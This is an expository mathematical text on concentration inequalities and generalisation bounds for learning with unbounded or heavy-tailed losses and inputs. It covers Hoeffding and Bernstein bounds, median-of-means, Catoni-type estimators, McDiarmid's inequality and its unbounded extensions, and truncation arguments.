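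When a network's weights are random, as at the start of training, the tails of its activations can get heavier with depth. In a chain with one linear unit per layer, independent Gaussian weights and a fixed non-zero input, the activation after ℓ layers is a constant times a product of ℓ independent Gaussian variables. Each Gaussian has tail exponent 2, and the reciprocals of the exponents add, so the product's tail is of order exp(−t^(2/ℓ)), up to constants in the exponent. The activation is therefore subgaussian after one layer, subexponential after two, and heavier-tailed than any exponential from the third layer on.

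Many networks include a normalisation step that rescales each vector of d activations to length about √d. This bounds every coordinate, which rules out heavy tails in the strict sense, but it doesn't guarantee a small subgaussian norm. For example, a vector drawn uniformly from the scaled coordinate vectors √d e₁, …, √d e_d always has length √d, yet its subgaussian norm grows with d. If a few activations account for most of the length, and which ones do so varies by input, the normalised vector resembles this example more than a uniform point on the sphere.

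## Estimating the error of one predictor, then of many

If we fix a predictor h before drawing the sample, its losses L₁, …, L_n on the n examples are independent draws from one distribution, whose mean μ is the expected loss of h and whose variance we call σ². The distance between the average loss A and μ is the simplest case of the generalisation gap. If we pick h after looking at the sample, this reasoning no longer applies, because the choice favours predictors whose losses happened to be low. We can instead bound the gap for every candidate at once, which requires very high confidence in each bound.

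### What a variance alone gives

The average of n independent losses has variance σ²/n. Markov's inequality, applied to (A − μ)², gives Chebyshev's inequality:

P(|A − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(nε²).

Setting the right side equal to δ gives ε = σ/√(nδ). This error bound shrinks at the usual 1/√n rate, but it grows quickly as we require more confidence, since dividing δ by 100 multiplies the bound by 10.

### The exponential moment method

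The exponential moment method, applied earlier to a single variable, makes confidence much cheaper when applied to a sum. Let S be the sum of the centred losses Lᵢ − μ, and let Λ(u) = log E exp(u(L − μ)) be the logarithm of the moment generating function of one of them. For any u > 0,

P(A − μ ≥ ε) = P(exp(uS) ≥ exp(unε))

≤ exp(−unε) E exp(uS), by Markov's inequality,

= exp(−unε) ∏ E exp(u(Lᵢ − μ)), by independence,

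= exp(−n[uε − Λ(u)]).

As before, we choose the u that minimizes the right side. Only the Markov step loosens the bound, and only slightly. By Cramér's theorem, the best u gives the correct exponent as n grows. The textbook chapter *Basic Probability Inequalities for Sums of Independent Random Variables* proves this by reweighting the distribution by exp(uL), which moves its mean to just above μ + ε and makes the rare event typical.

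If the loss is subgaussian with variance proxy s², then Λ(u) ≤ s²u²/2 for every u. The exponent is at most −n(uε − s²u²/2), which is smallest at u = ε/s². The same argument for −S covers the other tail, and adding the two probabilities gives Hoeffding's inequality:

P(|A − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/(2s²)).

Equivalently, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average is within s√(2 log(2/δ)/n) of μ. Dividing δ by 100 adds only 4.6 to the logarithm. For a loss between 0 and 1, the variance proxy s² is at most 1/4, so the probability that the average differs from μ by at least ε is at most 2 exp(−2nε²).

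### Why subexponential losses have two regimes

For a subexponential loss, the quadratic bound Λ(u) ≤ s²u²/2 holds only for |u| ≤ 1/b, where s and b are constants of the distribution. As with a single variable, this cap splits the bound in two. Hoeffding's choice u = ε/s² is allowed as long as ε ≤ s²/b. For larger ε, the best allowed choice is u = 1/b, and the exponent is

−n(ε/b − s²/(2b²)) ≤ −nε/(2b),

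because s²/b is less than ε. Together the two cases give Bernstein's inequality:

- P(|A − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/(2s²)) if ε ≤ s²/b,
- P(|A − μ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε/(2b)) if ε > s²/b.

The two regimes correspond to two ways an average can deviate from its mean. In the first, many losses are each slightly too large, and their sum behaves as the central limit theorem predicts. In the second, a single loss of about nε moves the average by ε, and for an exponential tail such a loss has probability of order exp(−nε/K). Vershynin points out that the exponential part of the bound is no worse than the tail of the worst term.

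The boundary s²/b does not depend on n, but typical deviations shrink like 1/√n, so the Gaussian regime covers more standard deviations as n grows. The exponential regime matters only when log(2/δ) exceeds ns²/(2b²), which happens when the required confidence is very high for the sample size.

Bernstein's inequality is also useful for bounded losses, where it can replace the variance proxy with the variance. If a loss never exceeds its mean by more than B, then

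P(A − μ ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2σ² + 2Bε/3)).

For a classifier that rarely errs, σ² is far below the 1/4 in Hoeffding's bound, which is why this version needed so few examples for the 1% event earlier.

### A squared Gaussian error

Suppose a regression predictor's error h(x) − y is a standard Gaussian variable Z, and the loss is its square. Then μ = 1 and σ² = 2. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply, because this loss is only subexponential. For |u| < 1/2, the logarithm of the moment generating function of Z² − 1, given earlier, has the expansion

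Λ(u) = −u − ½ log(1 − 2u) = Σ (2u)^k/(2k), summed over k = 2, 3, 4, …

Since 1/(2k) ≤ 1/4, comparison with a geometric series gives Λ(u) ≤ u²/(1 − 2|u|), which is at most 2u² for |u| ≤ 1/4. So s² = 4 and b = 4, and Bernstein's inequality reads

P(|A − 1| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/8) for ε ≤ 1,

with ε in place of ε² for larger deviations. De Lima (2025), in *Topics in Probability, Parametric Estimation and Stochastic Calculus*, uses the same bound to show that a Gaussian vector's length is nearly constant in high dimensions. For n = 1,000 it compares with Chebyshev's inequality as follows.

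| Failure probability δ | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| one in a million | 0.34 | 45 |

At a failure probability of 1%, the subexponential condition gives an error bound about half as large as the one from Chebyshev's inequality. At a failure probability of one in a million, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that an expected loss of 1 is within 45 of the observed average, which is useless.

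Neither column gives the true deviation. By the normal approximation, the average differs from 1 by more than 0.115 about 1% of the time. Bernstein's bound is too large partly because it rounds u²/(1 − 2|u|) up to 2u². A problem set from MIT's *18.S997 Spring 2015* (2015) keeps the sharper form and shows that the upper deviation exceeds 2√(t/n) + 2t/n with probability at most exp(−t). With t = log(2/δ), this lowers 0.21 to 0.16 and 0.34 to 0.27.

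The exponential regime does not affect these figures, because it starts at ε = 1, where the failure probability is already below 2 exp(−125). It does matter with only 20 examples, where the bound at δ = 1% is 2.1 and the Gaussian formula would give 1.5.

### From one predictor to a million

Now suppose there are M candidate predictors, all fixed before the sample is drawn. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of M events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. So if each predictor's average loss on the sample differs from its expected loss by more than ε with probability at most δ/M, then with probability at least 1 − δ all M averages are within ε of their expected losses.

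The guarantee then also covers a predictor chosen using the sample. Suppose the learner picks the candidate with the lowest average loss on the sample. Its expected loss is at most that average plus ε. The average is no higher than that of the candidate with the lowest expected loss, whose average is at most its expected loss plus ε. The chosen predictor's expected loss is therefore within 2ε of the lowest among the M candidates.

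The only change to the formulas is that δ/M replaces δ. For subgaussian losses with proxy s², the bound becomes

ε = s√(2 log(2M/δ)/n),

while Chebyshev's inequality gives σ√(M/(nδ)). The number of candidates enters the first through its logarithm and the second through its square root.

*Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2010) gives an example in which M is about 1.7 × 10¹³, the number of ways to select 10 parameters out of 100. The table shows the bounds for n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, with one candidate, a million candidates, and the number in Catoni's example. Kurtosis is the fourth central moment divided by the squared variance.

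| Assumption on each loss | M = 1 | M = 1,000,000 | M = 1.7 × 10¹³ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| subgaussian, variance proxy 1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| square of a standard Gaussian | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| variance 1, kurtosis at most 10 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 12 |
| variance 1 | 0.1 | 100 | 416,000 |

For a single predictor at 99% confidence, light tails improve the bound only by a factor of three. They help most with many predictors, where log M replaces M. Reaching ε = 0.1 for a million candidates takes about 3,800 examples with the subgaussian bound and ten billion with Chebyshev's inequality. Doubling the number of candidates adds about 140 examples to the subgaussian figure and doubles the Chebyshev figure.

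The third row uses a bound by Catoni for the plain average, assuming a finite fourth moment. This assumption is far weaker than the subgaussian or subexponential one, but it is enough to remove most of the excess error for a million candidates. The bound still grows like the fourth root of M, so it is too large to be useful for the largest class.

The logarithm is unavoidable. If the M averages are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1/n, the largest deviation of an average above its mean is about √(2 log M/n). For a million candidates this is 0.053, close to the 0.06 in the table. For an infinite class, the union bound over single predictors gives no useful bound, so other tools are needed.

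### Catoni's lower bound for the plain average

One might suspect that the figure of 100 only reflects a crude inequality. Catoni showed that it does not. For a given variance σ² and deviation η, let the centred loss equal nη or −nη with probability σ²/(2n²η²) each, and 0 otherwise. The variance is then exactly σ². If exactly one of the n values is non-zero, the average is off by exactly η, so

P(|A − μ| ≥ η) ≥ (σ²/(nη²)) (1 − σ²/(n²η²))^(n−1).

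The first factor is Chebyshev's bound, and the second is close to 1 whenever that bound is small. So no argument that uses only the variance can prove a noticeably better guarantee for the plain average.

In the example with a million candidates, η = 100 and n = 10,000, so the centred loss is plus or minus one million with total probability one in a trillion. Adding one million to every value makes the loss nonnegative without changing any deviation from the mean. A single predictor's average is off by 100 with probability about 10⁻⁸. If a million such predictors have independent losses, the chance that at least one average is off by 100 is about 1%. The union bound gives about the same value, so it isn't loose here either.

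The bad distribution depends on n and δ. For any fixed distribution with finite variance and any fixed confidence level, the central limit theorem implies that the average's deviations become approximately Gaussian as n grows. Catoni suggests that this is one reason the average's weakness went unnoticed for so long. A learner with a given sample and many candidate predictors cannot rely on that limit.

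### Median-of-means

The lower bound applies to the plain average but not to median-of-means, another estimate of the same expected loss. Median-of-means, which dates from the 1980s, splits the sample into k blocks of m = n/k examples, averages the losses in each block, and reports the median of the k averages. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*, prove in a few lines that it has Gaussian-type deviations whenever the variance is finite.

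Each block average has variance σ²/m. By Chebyshev's inequality, it misses μ by more than 2σ/√m with probability at most 1/4. If the median misses by more than this, then so do at least half of the blocks. The blocks are independent, so the number that miss is at most a binomial variable with k trials and success probability 1/4, and its expected share of the blocks is at most 1/4. For the share to reach 1/2, it must exceed this by 1/4. Hoeffding's inequality for variables between 0 and 1 bounds the probability by exp(−2k(1/4)²) = exp(−k/8). Choosing k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up, makes this at most δ, and the error is then at most

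2σ/√m = 2σ√(k/n) ≈ σ√(32 log(1/δ)/n).

The proof still uses an exponential inequality, but applies it to the indicators of whether each block misses, which are bounded no matter how heavy the loss's tail is.

For a million candidates with variance one, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, median-of-means uses 148 blocks of 67 or 68 examples each and has an error of about 0.24, compared with 100 for the plain average. A learner that picks the candidate with the lowest median-of-means estimate therefore gets a logarithmic dependence on M by assuming only finite variance. This is the main argument against assuming light tails, which give the plain average the same guarantee but are not required for learning from many candidates.

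Changing the estimator has two drawbacks. If each loss is convex in the parameters, so is the average that ordinary training minimises, but a median of block averages generally is not. The constant is also larger, √32 instead of √2, and only part of the increase is slack in the proof. Lugosi and Mendelson report that, when the third moment is finite and the number of blocks grows more slowly than √n, the estimator's limiting variance is π/2 times that of the plain average. This makes its confidence intervals about 25% wider, even for Gaussian losses.

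The number of blocks also depends on δ, so the user must choose a confidence level first and gets a different estimate for each choice. The plain average of subgaussian losses doesn't require this choice. *Sub-Gaussian mean estimators* (2015), by Devroye, Lerasle, Lugosi and Oliveira, distinguishes estimators designed for one δ from those that work for a whole range, and proves that under finite variance alone, no single estimator works for a useful range of δ.

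Lugosi and Mendelson give a simplified version of the proof, which compares n Poisson losses of mean 1/n with n Poisson losses of mean c/n, for a large whole number c. Given that the losses add up to c, the two samples have the same distribution, so no estimator can tell them apart. An estimator that is accurate at moderate confidence for the second distribution must usually answer about c/n when the total is c. Under the first distribution, that answer is wrong by about c/n, and a total of c has probability of order 1/c!, or roughly exp(−c log c). A Gaussian-type guarantee permits an error of that size only with probability of order exp(−c²/L²) for some constant L. This is smaller for large c, so the estimator errs more often than the guarantee allows.

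If the distribution has a finite third moment, the number of blocks can be chosen without knowing δ. A number proportional to √n works for every δ down to about exp(−c₀√n), where c₀ depends on the distribution.

### The best constant under finite variance

For Gaussian losses with known variance, Catoni proved that no estimator has smaller worst-case deviations than the plain average. Any estimator that works for all distributions with finite variance must also work for Gaussian ones, so its error cannot be smaller than about σ√(2 log(1/δ)/n) when δ is small. The question is whether a single estimator can reach this bound for every such distribution.

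Catoni came close by altering the equation that defines the average. The plain average is the number y for which the differences Lᵢ − y sum to zero. Catoni's estimator solves

Σ ψ(α(Lᵢ − y)) = 0,

where ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x). For small x, ψ(x) is close to x. For large x it grows only logarithmically, so a single huge loss has little influence. The choice of ψ also rescues the exponential moment method. Since exp(ψ(x)) ≤ 1 + x + x²/2 for every x, the expectation of exp(ψ(α(L − y))) involves only the mean and variance of L. With a suitable α, the error is at most

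σ√(2 log(2/δ)/(n − 2 log(2/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million candidates with variance one, this is 0.06, the same as the bound for the plain average of subgaussian losses. The catch is that α depends on δ and on σ, or at least on an upper bound for σ.

Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in $\mathbb{R}$*, removed the need to know the variance. Their estimator has error at most σ(1 + o(1))√(2 log(1/δ)/n) for every distribution with finite variance, where the o(1) term vanishes as δ and log(1/δ)/n both tend to zero. It starts from a median-of-means estimate, then replaces a fraction of each example with that estimate. The fraction is proportional to the example's squared distance from the estimate, capped at one, and scaled so that the fractions add up to ⅓ log(1/δ). At n = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁸, they add up to only about six examples.

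The factor of one third corrects for skewness. If a loss is 1 with small probability and 0 otherwise, the number of ones in the sample is roughly a Poisson variable, which is right-skewed. The range of counts with probability above δ is centred about ⅓ log(1/δ) above the mean, so the estimator has to subtract that amount. *Optimality in Mean Estimation* (2023), by Lee, Valiant and others, extends the problem beyond worst-case distributions.

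Finite variance is the weakest moment condition that permits such a rate. If the loss has only a finite moment of order 1 + a, with a between 0 and 1, then median-of-means has an error of order (log(1/δ)/n)^(a/(1+a)), and a matching lower bound holds for every estimator, according to Lugosi and Mendelson's survey. At a = 1/2, the error falls only as n^(−1/3).

These estimators can help even when the loss is subgaussian, if its variance proxy is far above its variance. One of Catoni's simulations draws from a standard Gaussian with probability 0.99 and from a Gaussian with standard deviation 30 otherwise. The mixture has variance 9.99 but variance proxy 900. For n = 1,000 and δ = 1%, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of the plain average by 3.1, while Chebyshev's inequality, which doesn't use the light tail, bounds it by 1.0. If the variance is known, the bound for Catoni's estimator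 is 0.33. Across simulations with mixtures of two or three Gaussians, Catoni found that the new estimators could narrow 90% confidence intervals by more than a quarter. On purely Gaussian samples, they coincided with the plain average.

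## Bounding the error of a whole class of predictors on unbounded inputs

For an infinite class, such as the linear predictors, the usual substitute for the union bound is to treat the worst gap in the class as one random variable. Write z = (x, y) for an example and ℓ_h(z) for the loss of predictor h on it. The worst gap is

G = sup_h [E ℓ_h(z) − (1/n) Σ ℓ_h(zᵢ)],

where sup_h means the least upper bound over all h in the class. If G is small, the training loss is a reliable guide to expected loss, whichever predictor the algorithm picks. The standard proof bounds the expectation of G, then bounds how far G can rise above its expectation. Unbounded inputs do little harm to the bound on the expectation, but they break the usual argument about the fluctuation.

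### Symmetrisation and the Rademacher complexity

Draw a second sample z′₁, …, z′_n, independent of the first. The expected loss of h is the expectation of its average loss on this second sample. Moving that expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result, so

E G ≤ E sup_h (1/n) Σ [ℓ_h(z′ᵢ) − ℓ_h(zᵢ)].

Swapping zᵢ with z′ᵢ flips the sign of the i-th difference but leaves the joint distribution unchanged. We may therefore multiply each difference by a random sign εᵢ, equal to −1 or +1 with probability one half each. Splitting the supremum in two then gives

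E G ≤ 2𝓡_n, where 𝓡_n = E sup_h (1/n) Σ εᵢ ℓ_h(zᵢ).

𝓡_n is the Rademacher complexity of the class of losses, which measures how well the losses can correlate with random noise. It is 0 for a single predictor and 1/2 for a class that can produce every pattern of zero-one losses on the sample.

For linear functions ⟨w, x⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ L, the supremum equals (L/n)‖Σ εᵢxᵢ‖. When we take the expected square of this norm, the cross terms vanish, so 𝓡_n ≤ L√(E‖x‖²/n), which is L√(d/n) for isotropic inputs. A contraction theorem extends the bound to any loss that is 1-Lipschitz in the prediction, such as the absolute error. This half of the proof uses only the variance of the inputs.

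### McDiarmid's inequality and where it fails

McDiarmid's bounded difference inequality, published in 1989, controls the fluctuation of G. Suppose that replacing the k-th example changes G by at most c_k, whatever the other examples are. Then

P(G − E G ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/Σ c_k²).

The proof reveals the examples one at a time and follows the conditional expectation of G. Given the earlier examples, the k-th step lies in an interval of width c_k, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds its moment generating function, and the exponents add as they do for a sum. If every loss lies between 0 and b, then c_k = b/n, and with probability at least 1 − δ

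G ≤ 2𝓡_n + b√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

*On the Concentration of the Minimizers of Empirical Risks* (Escande, 2023) reviews this argument and its main alternative, algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained predictor changes when one example changes. The classical bounds for both approaches use McDiarmid's inequality and contain the cap b.

For the absolute error |⟨w, x⟩ − y| with Gaussian inputs, moving one input by a distance r can change the average loss of some w by Lr/n. Since r has no limit, every c_k is infinite, and the inequality only bounds a probability by 1. This is true even though large r is extremely rare, because c_k does not depend on how likely each input is.

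The same weakness appears with bounded data. *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability* (Kontorovich, 2013) gives an example with n variables, each equal to −1 or +1, except that with probability of order exp(−n²) it is −n or n. Changing one variable can shift the average by 2, so McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that the average differs from its mean by more than ε by 2 exp(−ε²/(2n)). This bound gets worse as n grows, although the average behaves almost exactly like the average of n coin flips.

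### Light tails in place of bounded differences

Maurer and Pontil replace the cap on each difference by a condition on its tail. Let f be any function of n independent inputs. Its k-th centred conditional version is the random variable left when every input except the k-th is held fixed:

f_k = f(x₁, …, X_k, …, x_n) − E f(x₁, …, X_k, …, x_n).

McDiarmid's inequality needs the range of f_k to be finite. Maurer and Pontil need only a finite subgaussian or subexponential norm, uniformly over the values of the fixed inputs. Let V₂ be the largest value that Σ‖f_k‖²_ψ₂ can take as the fixed inputs vary, let V₁ be the same with ψ₁ norms, and let m be the largest single ‖f_k‖_ψ₁. Their two main inequalities are

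- subgaussian: P(f − E f > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(32e V₂)),
- subexponential: P(f − E f > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(4e² V₁ + 2e m t)).

The norms here follow the moment convention described earlier. If f is a sum, the inequalities reduce to those of Hoeffding and Bernstein, up to constants. (The constant 32e looks like a slip. The last step of the printed proof minimises 16e V₂β² − βt over β, which gives 64e.)

The proofs use the entropy method. The entropy of a variable Y is the mean of Y after reweighting its distribution by exp(Y), minus log E exp(Y). An integral of the entropies of γf, for γ between 0 and β, gives the logarithm of the moment generating function of f − E f at β. The entropy of f is at most a reweighted average of the sum of the entropies of the f_k, so it's enough to study one input at a time. In the subexponential case a power series bounds each of those entropies, and the integral comes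 to

log E exp(β(f − E f)) ≤ e²β²V₁/(1 − eβm).

The right side blows up at β = 1/(em), the same kind of cap that gave Bernstein's inequality its two regimes.

Another inequality in the same paper replaces the leading norms with ordinary moments. In one version the denominator is 2V₄ + 4e m t, where V₄ is the largest value of Σ(E f_k⁴)^(1/2). This inequality is useful when the f_k are usually much smaller than their tail norms.

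### Lipschitz losses and linear regression

Suppose every loss ℓ_h is L-Lipschitz in the example z, for some norm. Replacing z_k by an independent copy z′_k changes G by at most L‖z_k − z′_k‖/n. Averaging over the copy shows that the k-th conditional version of G has subexponential norm at most 2LK/n, where K is the subexponential norm of the length ‖z‖. This holds whatever the other examples are. Hence V₁ ≤ 4L²K²/n and m ≤ 2LK/n, and solving the subexponential inequality for t gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

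G ≤ 2𝓡_n + 4eLK [√(log(1/δ)/n) + log(1/δ)/n].

When n ≥ log(1/δ), the second term in the bracket is at most the first, so the fluctuation is at most 8eLK√(log(1/δ)/n). Maurer and Pontil state the theorem with the constant 16e because their short proof uses a general result on norms of sums. They mention that using the conditional versions directly improves the constant.

For linear regression, take weights with ‖w‖ ≤ L and a loss that is a 1-Lipschitz function of ⟨w, x⟩ − y. The absolute error qualifies, as does the Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out. Measure examples by L‖x‖ + |y|, which makes every loss 1-Lipschitz. If K_x and K_y are the subexponential norms of ‖x‖ and y, then for n ≥ log(1/δ) the gap is at most

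(8/√n)(LK_x + K_y)(1 + 2e√log(1/δ))

for all such w at once. Squared error lies outside the theorem, because its slope grows without limit.

Replacing the subexponential condition with the subgaussian one would not improve the rate. Maurer and Pontil point out that the subexponential bound is better when n ≥ log(1/δ), because both bounds have the same form and, in the moment convention, the ψ₁ norm never exceeds the ψ₂ norm. The constants differ slightly, so "no worse" is the safer claim. The restriction on n is mild, since 14 examples suffice at a failure probability of one in a million. The difference between the norms can be large for rare events. For example, the indicator of an event with probability one in a million has ψ₁ norm 0.027 and ψ₂ norm 0.115.

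Assuming subgaussian rather than subexponential inputs does not improve the bound at failure probabilities above exp(−n), because the subexponential bound is already in its Gaussian regime there. The stronger assumption would help at failure probabilities below exp(−n), but these are rarely needed.

### What a bound on the length costs

The norm K in these bounds belongs to the length of the input, and most learning theorems assume something about projections instead. Suppose each coordinate of x has subexponential norm at most K₀. For p ≥ 2, the triangle inequality applied to the squared coordinates gives

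(E‖x‖^p)^(2/p) ≤ Σ (E|xᵢ|^p)^(2/p) ≤ d K₀²p²,

so the length has subexponential norm at most 2K₀√d, whether or not the coordinates are independent. This is better than the general estimate in Maurer and Pontil, which adds up the coordinates' norms and grows like d. The fluctuation term is then of order LK₀√(d log(1/δ)/n). Since 𝓡_n is already of order L√(d/n), the extra price is that log(1/δ) multiplies the dimension when one would hope to see it added.

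For Gaussian inputs, the fluctuation of G has a bound that doesn't depend on d. If the labels are fixed, G is an (L/√n)-Lipschitz function of all nd Gaussian coordinates together, so the classical concentration theorem bounds its fluctuation by L√(2 log(1/δ)/n). For subgaussian inputs in general, a bound that covers all Lipschitz classes must depend on d. Suppose the input is the earlier subgaussian vector, which is zero half the time and √2 times a standard Gaussian otherwise, and the only loss in the class is L‖x‖. The average loss then has standard deviation about L√(d/(2n)).

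A result on neural networks shows where the factor comes from. *Minimax Estimation of Neural Net Distance* (Ji and Liang, 2018) studies a distance used in the theory of generative adversarial networks, defined as the largest difference in mean output between two distributions that any network in a class can produce. To estimate it from subgaussian samples, Ji and Liang extend McDiarmid's inequality to subgaussian vectors, and d appears explicitly in the exponent. For networks of depth D whose weight matrices have bounded Frobenius norm, their Rademacher term grows like √(D + d), whereas applying the known bounds for bounded inputs would have given √(Dd). If instead the sum of absolute weights into each unit is bounded, the Rademacher term grows only like √(D + log d), but the fluctuation term still contains √(d log(1/δ)).

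A different norm would help here. Networks with that constraint are Lipschitz with respect to the largest coordinate of the input, and Maurer and Pontil's theorem allows any norm. The largest of d coordinates has a norm of order √(log d) if they are subgaussian and log d if they are subexponential. Both are far below √d, and this time the subgaussian assumption does give a smaller bound.

### Kontorovich's result and algorithmic stability

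Kontorovich had found an unbounded version of McDiarmid's inequality some years earlier, for data in any space with a distance ρ. Let X and X′ be independent draws and ε a random sign. The subgaussian diameter Δ is the smallest s for which s² is a variance proxy of ερ(X, X′). It never exceeds the ordinary diameter and can be finite when that is infinite: for a standard Gaussian on the real line, Δ = √2. If changing the inputs changes f by at most the sum of the distances moved, then

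P(|f − E f| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2nΔ²)).

The proof follows McDiarmid's until the step that needs a bounded range. There, Kontorovich pairs each difference f(…, X, …) − f(…, X′, …) with its negative. Since e^a + e^(−a) increases with |a|, the distance ρ(X, X′) can replace the difference. The exponent is a quarter of McDiarmid's when the diameters are equal.

The application is to stability. Suppose that moving one training example by a distance r changes the trained predictor's loss on any test example by at most β₁r, and that moving the test example by r changes the loss by at most β₂r. (Kontorovich uses one constant for both.) The gap between expected and training loss is then a Lipschitz function of the sample with constant 2β₁ + β₂/n, and the inequality bounds its fluctuation by

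(2nβ₁ + β₂) Δ √(2 log(1/δ)/n).

For bounded losses, the classical bound of Bousquet and Elisseeff has the same form, with the loss cap b in place of β₂Δ. When β₁ is of order 1/n, both bounds decay like 1/√n.

Kontorovich also bounds the expected gap by β²Δ²/2, but this can't hold in general. Multiplying the loss by a constant c multiplies the gap and β by c but the bound by c², so a positive gap exceeds the bound when c is small enough. Averaging the effect of one swapped example gives a bound of β₁Δ instead, which is still small enough for the argument. The length problem remains, since Δ is at least √(2d) for a standard Gaussian vector under Euclidean distance.

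Maurer and Pontil extended the concentration inequality to subexponential diameters, and *Algorithmic Stability Unleashed* (2024) extended it further to subweibull diameters, which also allow tails heavier than exponential.

### Truncation

Another approach is to truncate the inputs so that results for bounded inputs apply. We choose a radius M large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every input in the sample has norm at most M. We then apply McDiarmid's inequality, or any other result for bounded inputs, to inputs inside the ball of radius M, and add the expected loss from inputs outside it, since under this event the sample contains none of them.

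The required radius follows from an average over directions. Let v be uniform on the unit sphere and independent of x, with first coordinate v₁. By symmetry,

E|⟨x, v⟩|^p = E‖x‖^p · E|v₁|^p,

and the p-th root of E|v₁|^p is of order √(p/(d + p)). If every projection of x has subgaussian norm at most K, the left side is at most (K√p)^p, so (E‖x‖^p)^(1/p) is at most of order K√(d + p). For subexponential projections the corresponding order is K√(dp + p²). By Markov's inequality, the length exceeds e times its p-th moment norm with probability at most exp(−p), and p = log(n/δ) covers all n examples. The table sets K = 1 and omits constant factors.

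| Condition on every projection | Order of M² | d = 100, n = 1,000,000, δ = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| subgaussian | d + log(n/δ) | 120 |
| subexponential | d log(n/δ) + log²(n/δ) | 2,200 |
| bounded fourth moment | d√(n/δ) | 1,000,000 |

The product d log n in the subexponential row is attained, up to constants, by a standard Gaussian vector multiplied by the square root of an independent exponential variable with mean one. Every projection of this vector has a Laplace distribution, but its squared length is about d times the exponential variable, so the largest squared length among n samples is about d log n.

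How much the radius matters depends on how the bounded theorem uses it. Sahoo, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions*, apply truncation to flow matching, a way of generating data in which a network learns a velocity field that carries random noise to samples from the target distribution. They assume that each projection of the noise and of the data exceeds t with probability at most 2 exp(−t²/(cσ²)), and they set

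M² = 4cσ²(d log 5 + s + log(4n²)).

The term d log 5 comes from a set of 5^d directions chosen so that a vector's length is at most twice its largest projection onto any of them. A union bound over these directions shows that all n pairs of noise and data points lie inside the ball except with probability exp(−s)/n.

Training uses squared error, whose slope inside the ball is proportional to M plus a bound on the network's output. The square of this slope multiplies the error bound. For large M and a network with P parameters, the bound is of order M²P/n, apart from logarithms and the error of the best network in the class. The theorem assumes that training finds the exact minimiser. Subgaussian data therefore contribute a factor of d + log n, and putting the subexponential radius into the same formula would raise this to about d log n when d is large. In experiments with up to 32 dimensions,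 Sahoo and colleagues found that the error of the simplest variant fell almost in proportion to 1/n, as the theorem predicts, but they used an activation function that the theorem doesn't cover.

*Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the norm of the input matrix, which has one row for each of T tokens and d columns, exceeds t with probability at most (T + d) exp(−t²/(2ν²)). Truncating the input at a radius of order √(log n) makes the truncation error negligible, and the bound for a single-layer transformer decreases like √(log n)/n. However, ν depends on the dimensions of the input. For independent standard Gaussian entries, the paper's formula sets ν to the larger of T and d, while the norm of the matrix is close to √(Td).

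For multi-layer transformers, the radius appears in the bound only inside a logarithm, because a normalisation step keeps the final representation bounded. Assuming subgaussian rather than subexponential tails would therefore improve the bound very little, since it only reduces the radius from order log n to order √(log n).

Truncation error falls much more slowly when the inputs have heavy tails. If an input's length exceeds t with probability of order t^(−β) for some β > 2, truncating at radius M leaves an error of order M^(2−β). Li and colleagues combine truncation with a robust loss and report a rate of about n^(−(β−2)/(β−1)), which is n^(−2/3) for β = 4. They give n^(1/(β−2)) as the best radius, but their reported rate corresponds to a radius of n^(1/(β−1)), where an error term proportional to M/n equals the truncation error.

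Truncation can give tighter bounds than a concentration inequality made for unbounded data, even though it sounds cruder. One example has standard Gaussian inputs with d = 100, n = 10,000, δ = 1% and weights of norm at most 1. To isolate the effect of the inputs, every label is zero and the loss is the absolute error. The expected worst gap is at most 2√(d/n) = 0.2, and the methods bound the fluctuation above that expectation as follows.

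| Method | Bound on the fluctuation |
| --- | --- |
| Maurer and Pontil's theorem for Lipschitz classes, as stated | 9.3 |
| their subexponential inequality, applied directly to ‖x − x′‖ | 1.7 |
| their fourth-moment version, applied in the same way | 0.5 |
| truncation at M = 15.4, then McDiarmid | 0.25 |
| concentration theorem for Gaussian inputs | 0.03 |

The theorem for Lipschitz classes has the right dependence on n, but its constant is too large for the bound to be useful at this sample size. Truncation gives a good bound because a subgaussian vector in 100 dimensions is rarely much longer than √d, so the radius of the ball is hardly larger than the length of a typical input. The remaining factor of eight between truncation and the Gaussian theorem comes mostly from working with the lengths of the inputs.

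### A one-sided bound for heavy tails

Every method so far guards against a training loss that is too high as well as one that is too low. Only the second matters for overfitting, where a predictor does well on the sample but badly on new data. A very large loss in the sample makes the training loss too high, which is harmless here. Since most losses are nonnegative, no single example can lower the average much.

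In October 2026, Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, turned this observation into a bound for whole classes. Let p lie in (1, 2], and suppose that E ℓ_h(z)^p ≤ m_p for every h in the class, with all losses nonnegative. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

G ≤ 2𝓡_n + m_p^(1/p) [ (p/(p − 1)) log(1/δ)/n ]^((p−1)/p).

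For p = 2 the last term is √(2m₂ log(1/δ)/n), as for a subgaussian average. For p < 2 the losses may have infinite variance, but the dependence on δ is still only a power of log(1/δ).

The exponential moment method works here because it needs only E exp(−uℓ), which never exceeds 1 when ℓ and u are nonnegative. The elementary inequality e^(−a) ≤ 1 − a + a^p/p, valid for a ≥ 0, then gives

log E exp(u(E ℓ − ℓ)) ≤ u^p E ℓ^p/p.

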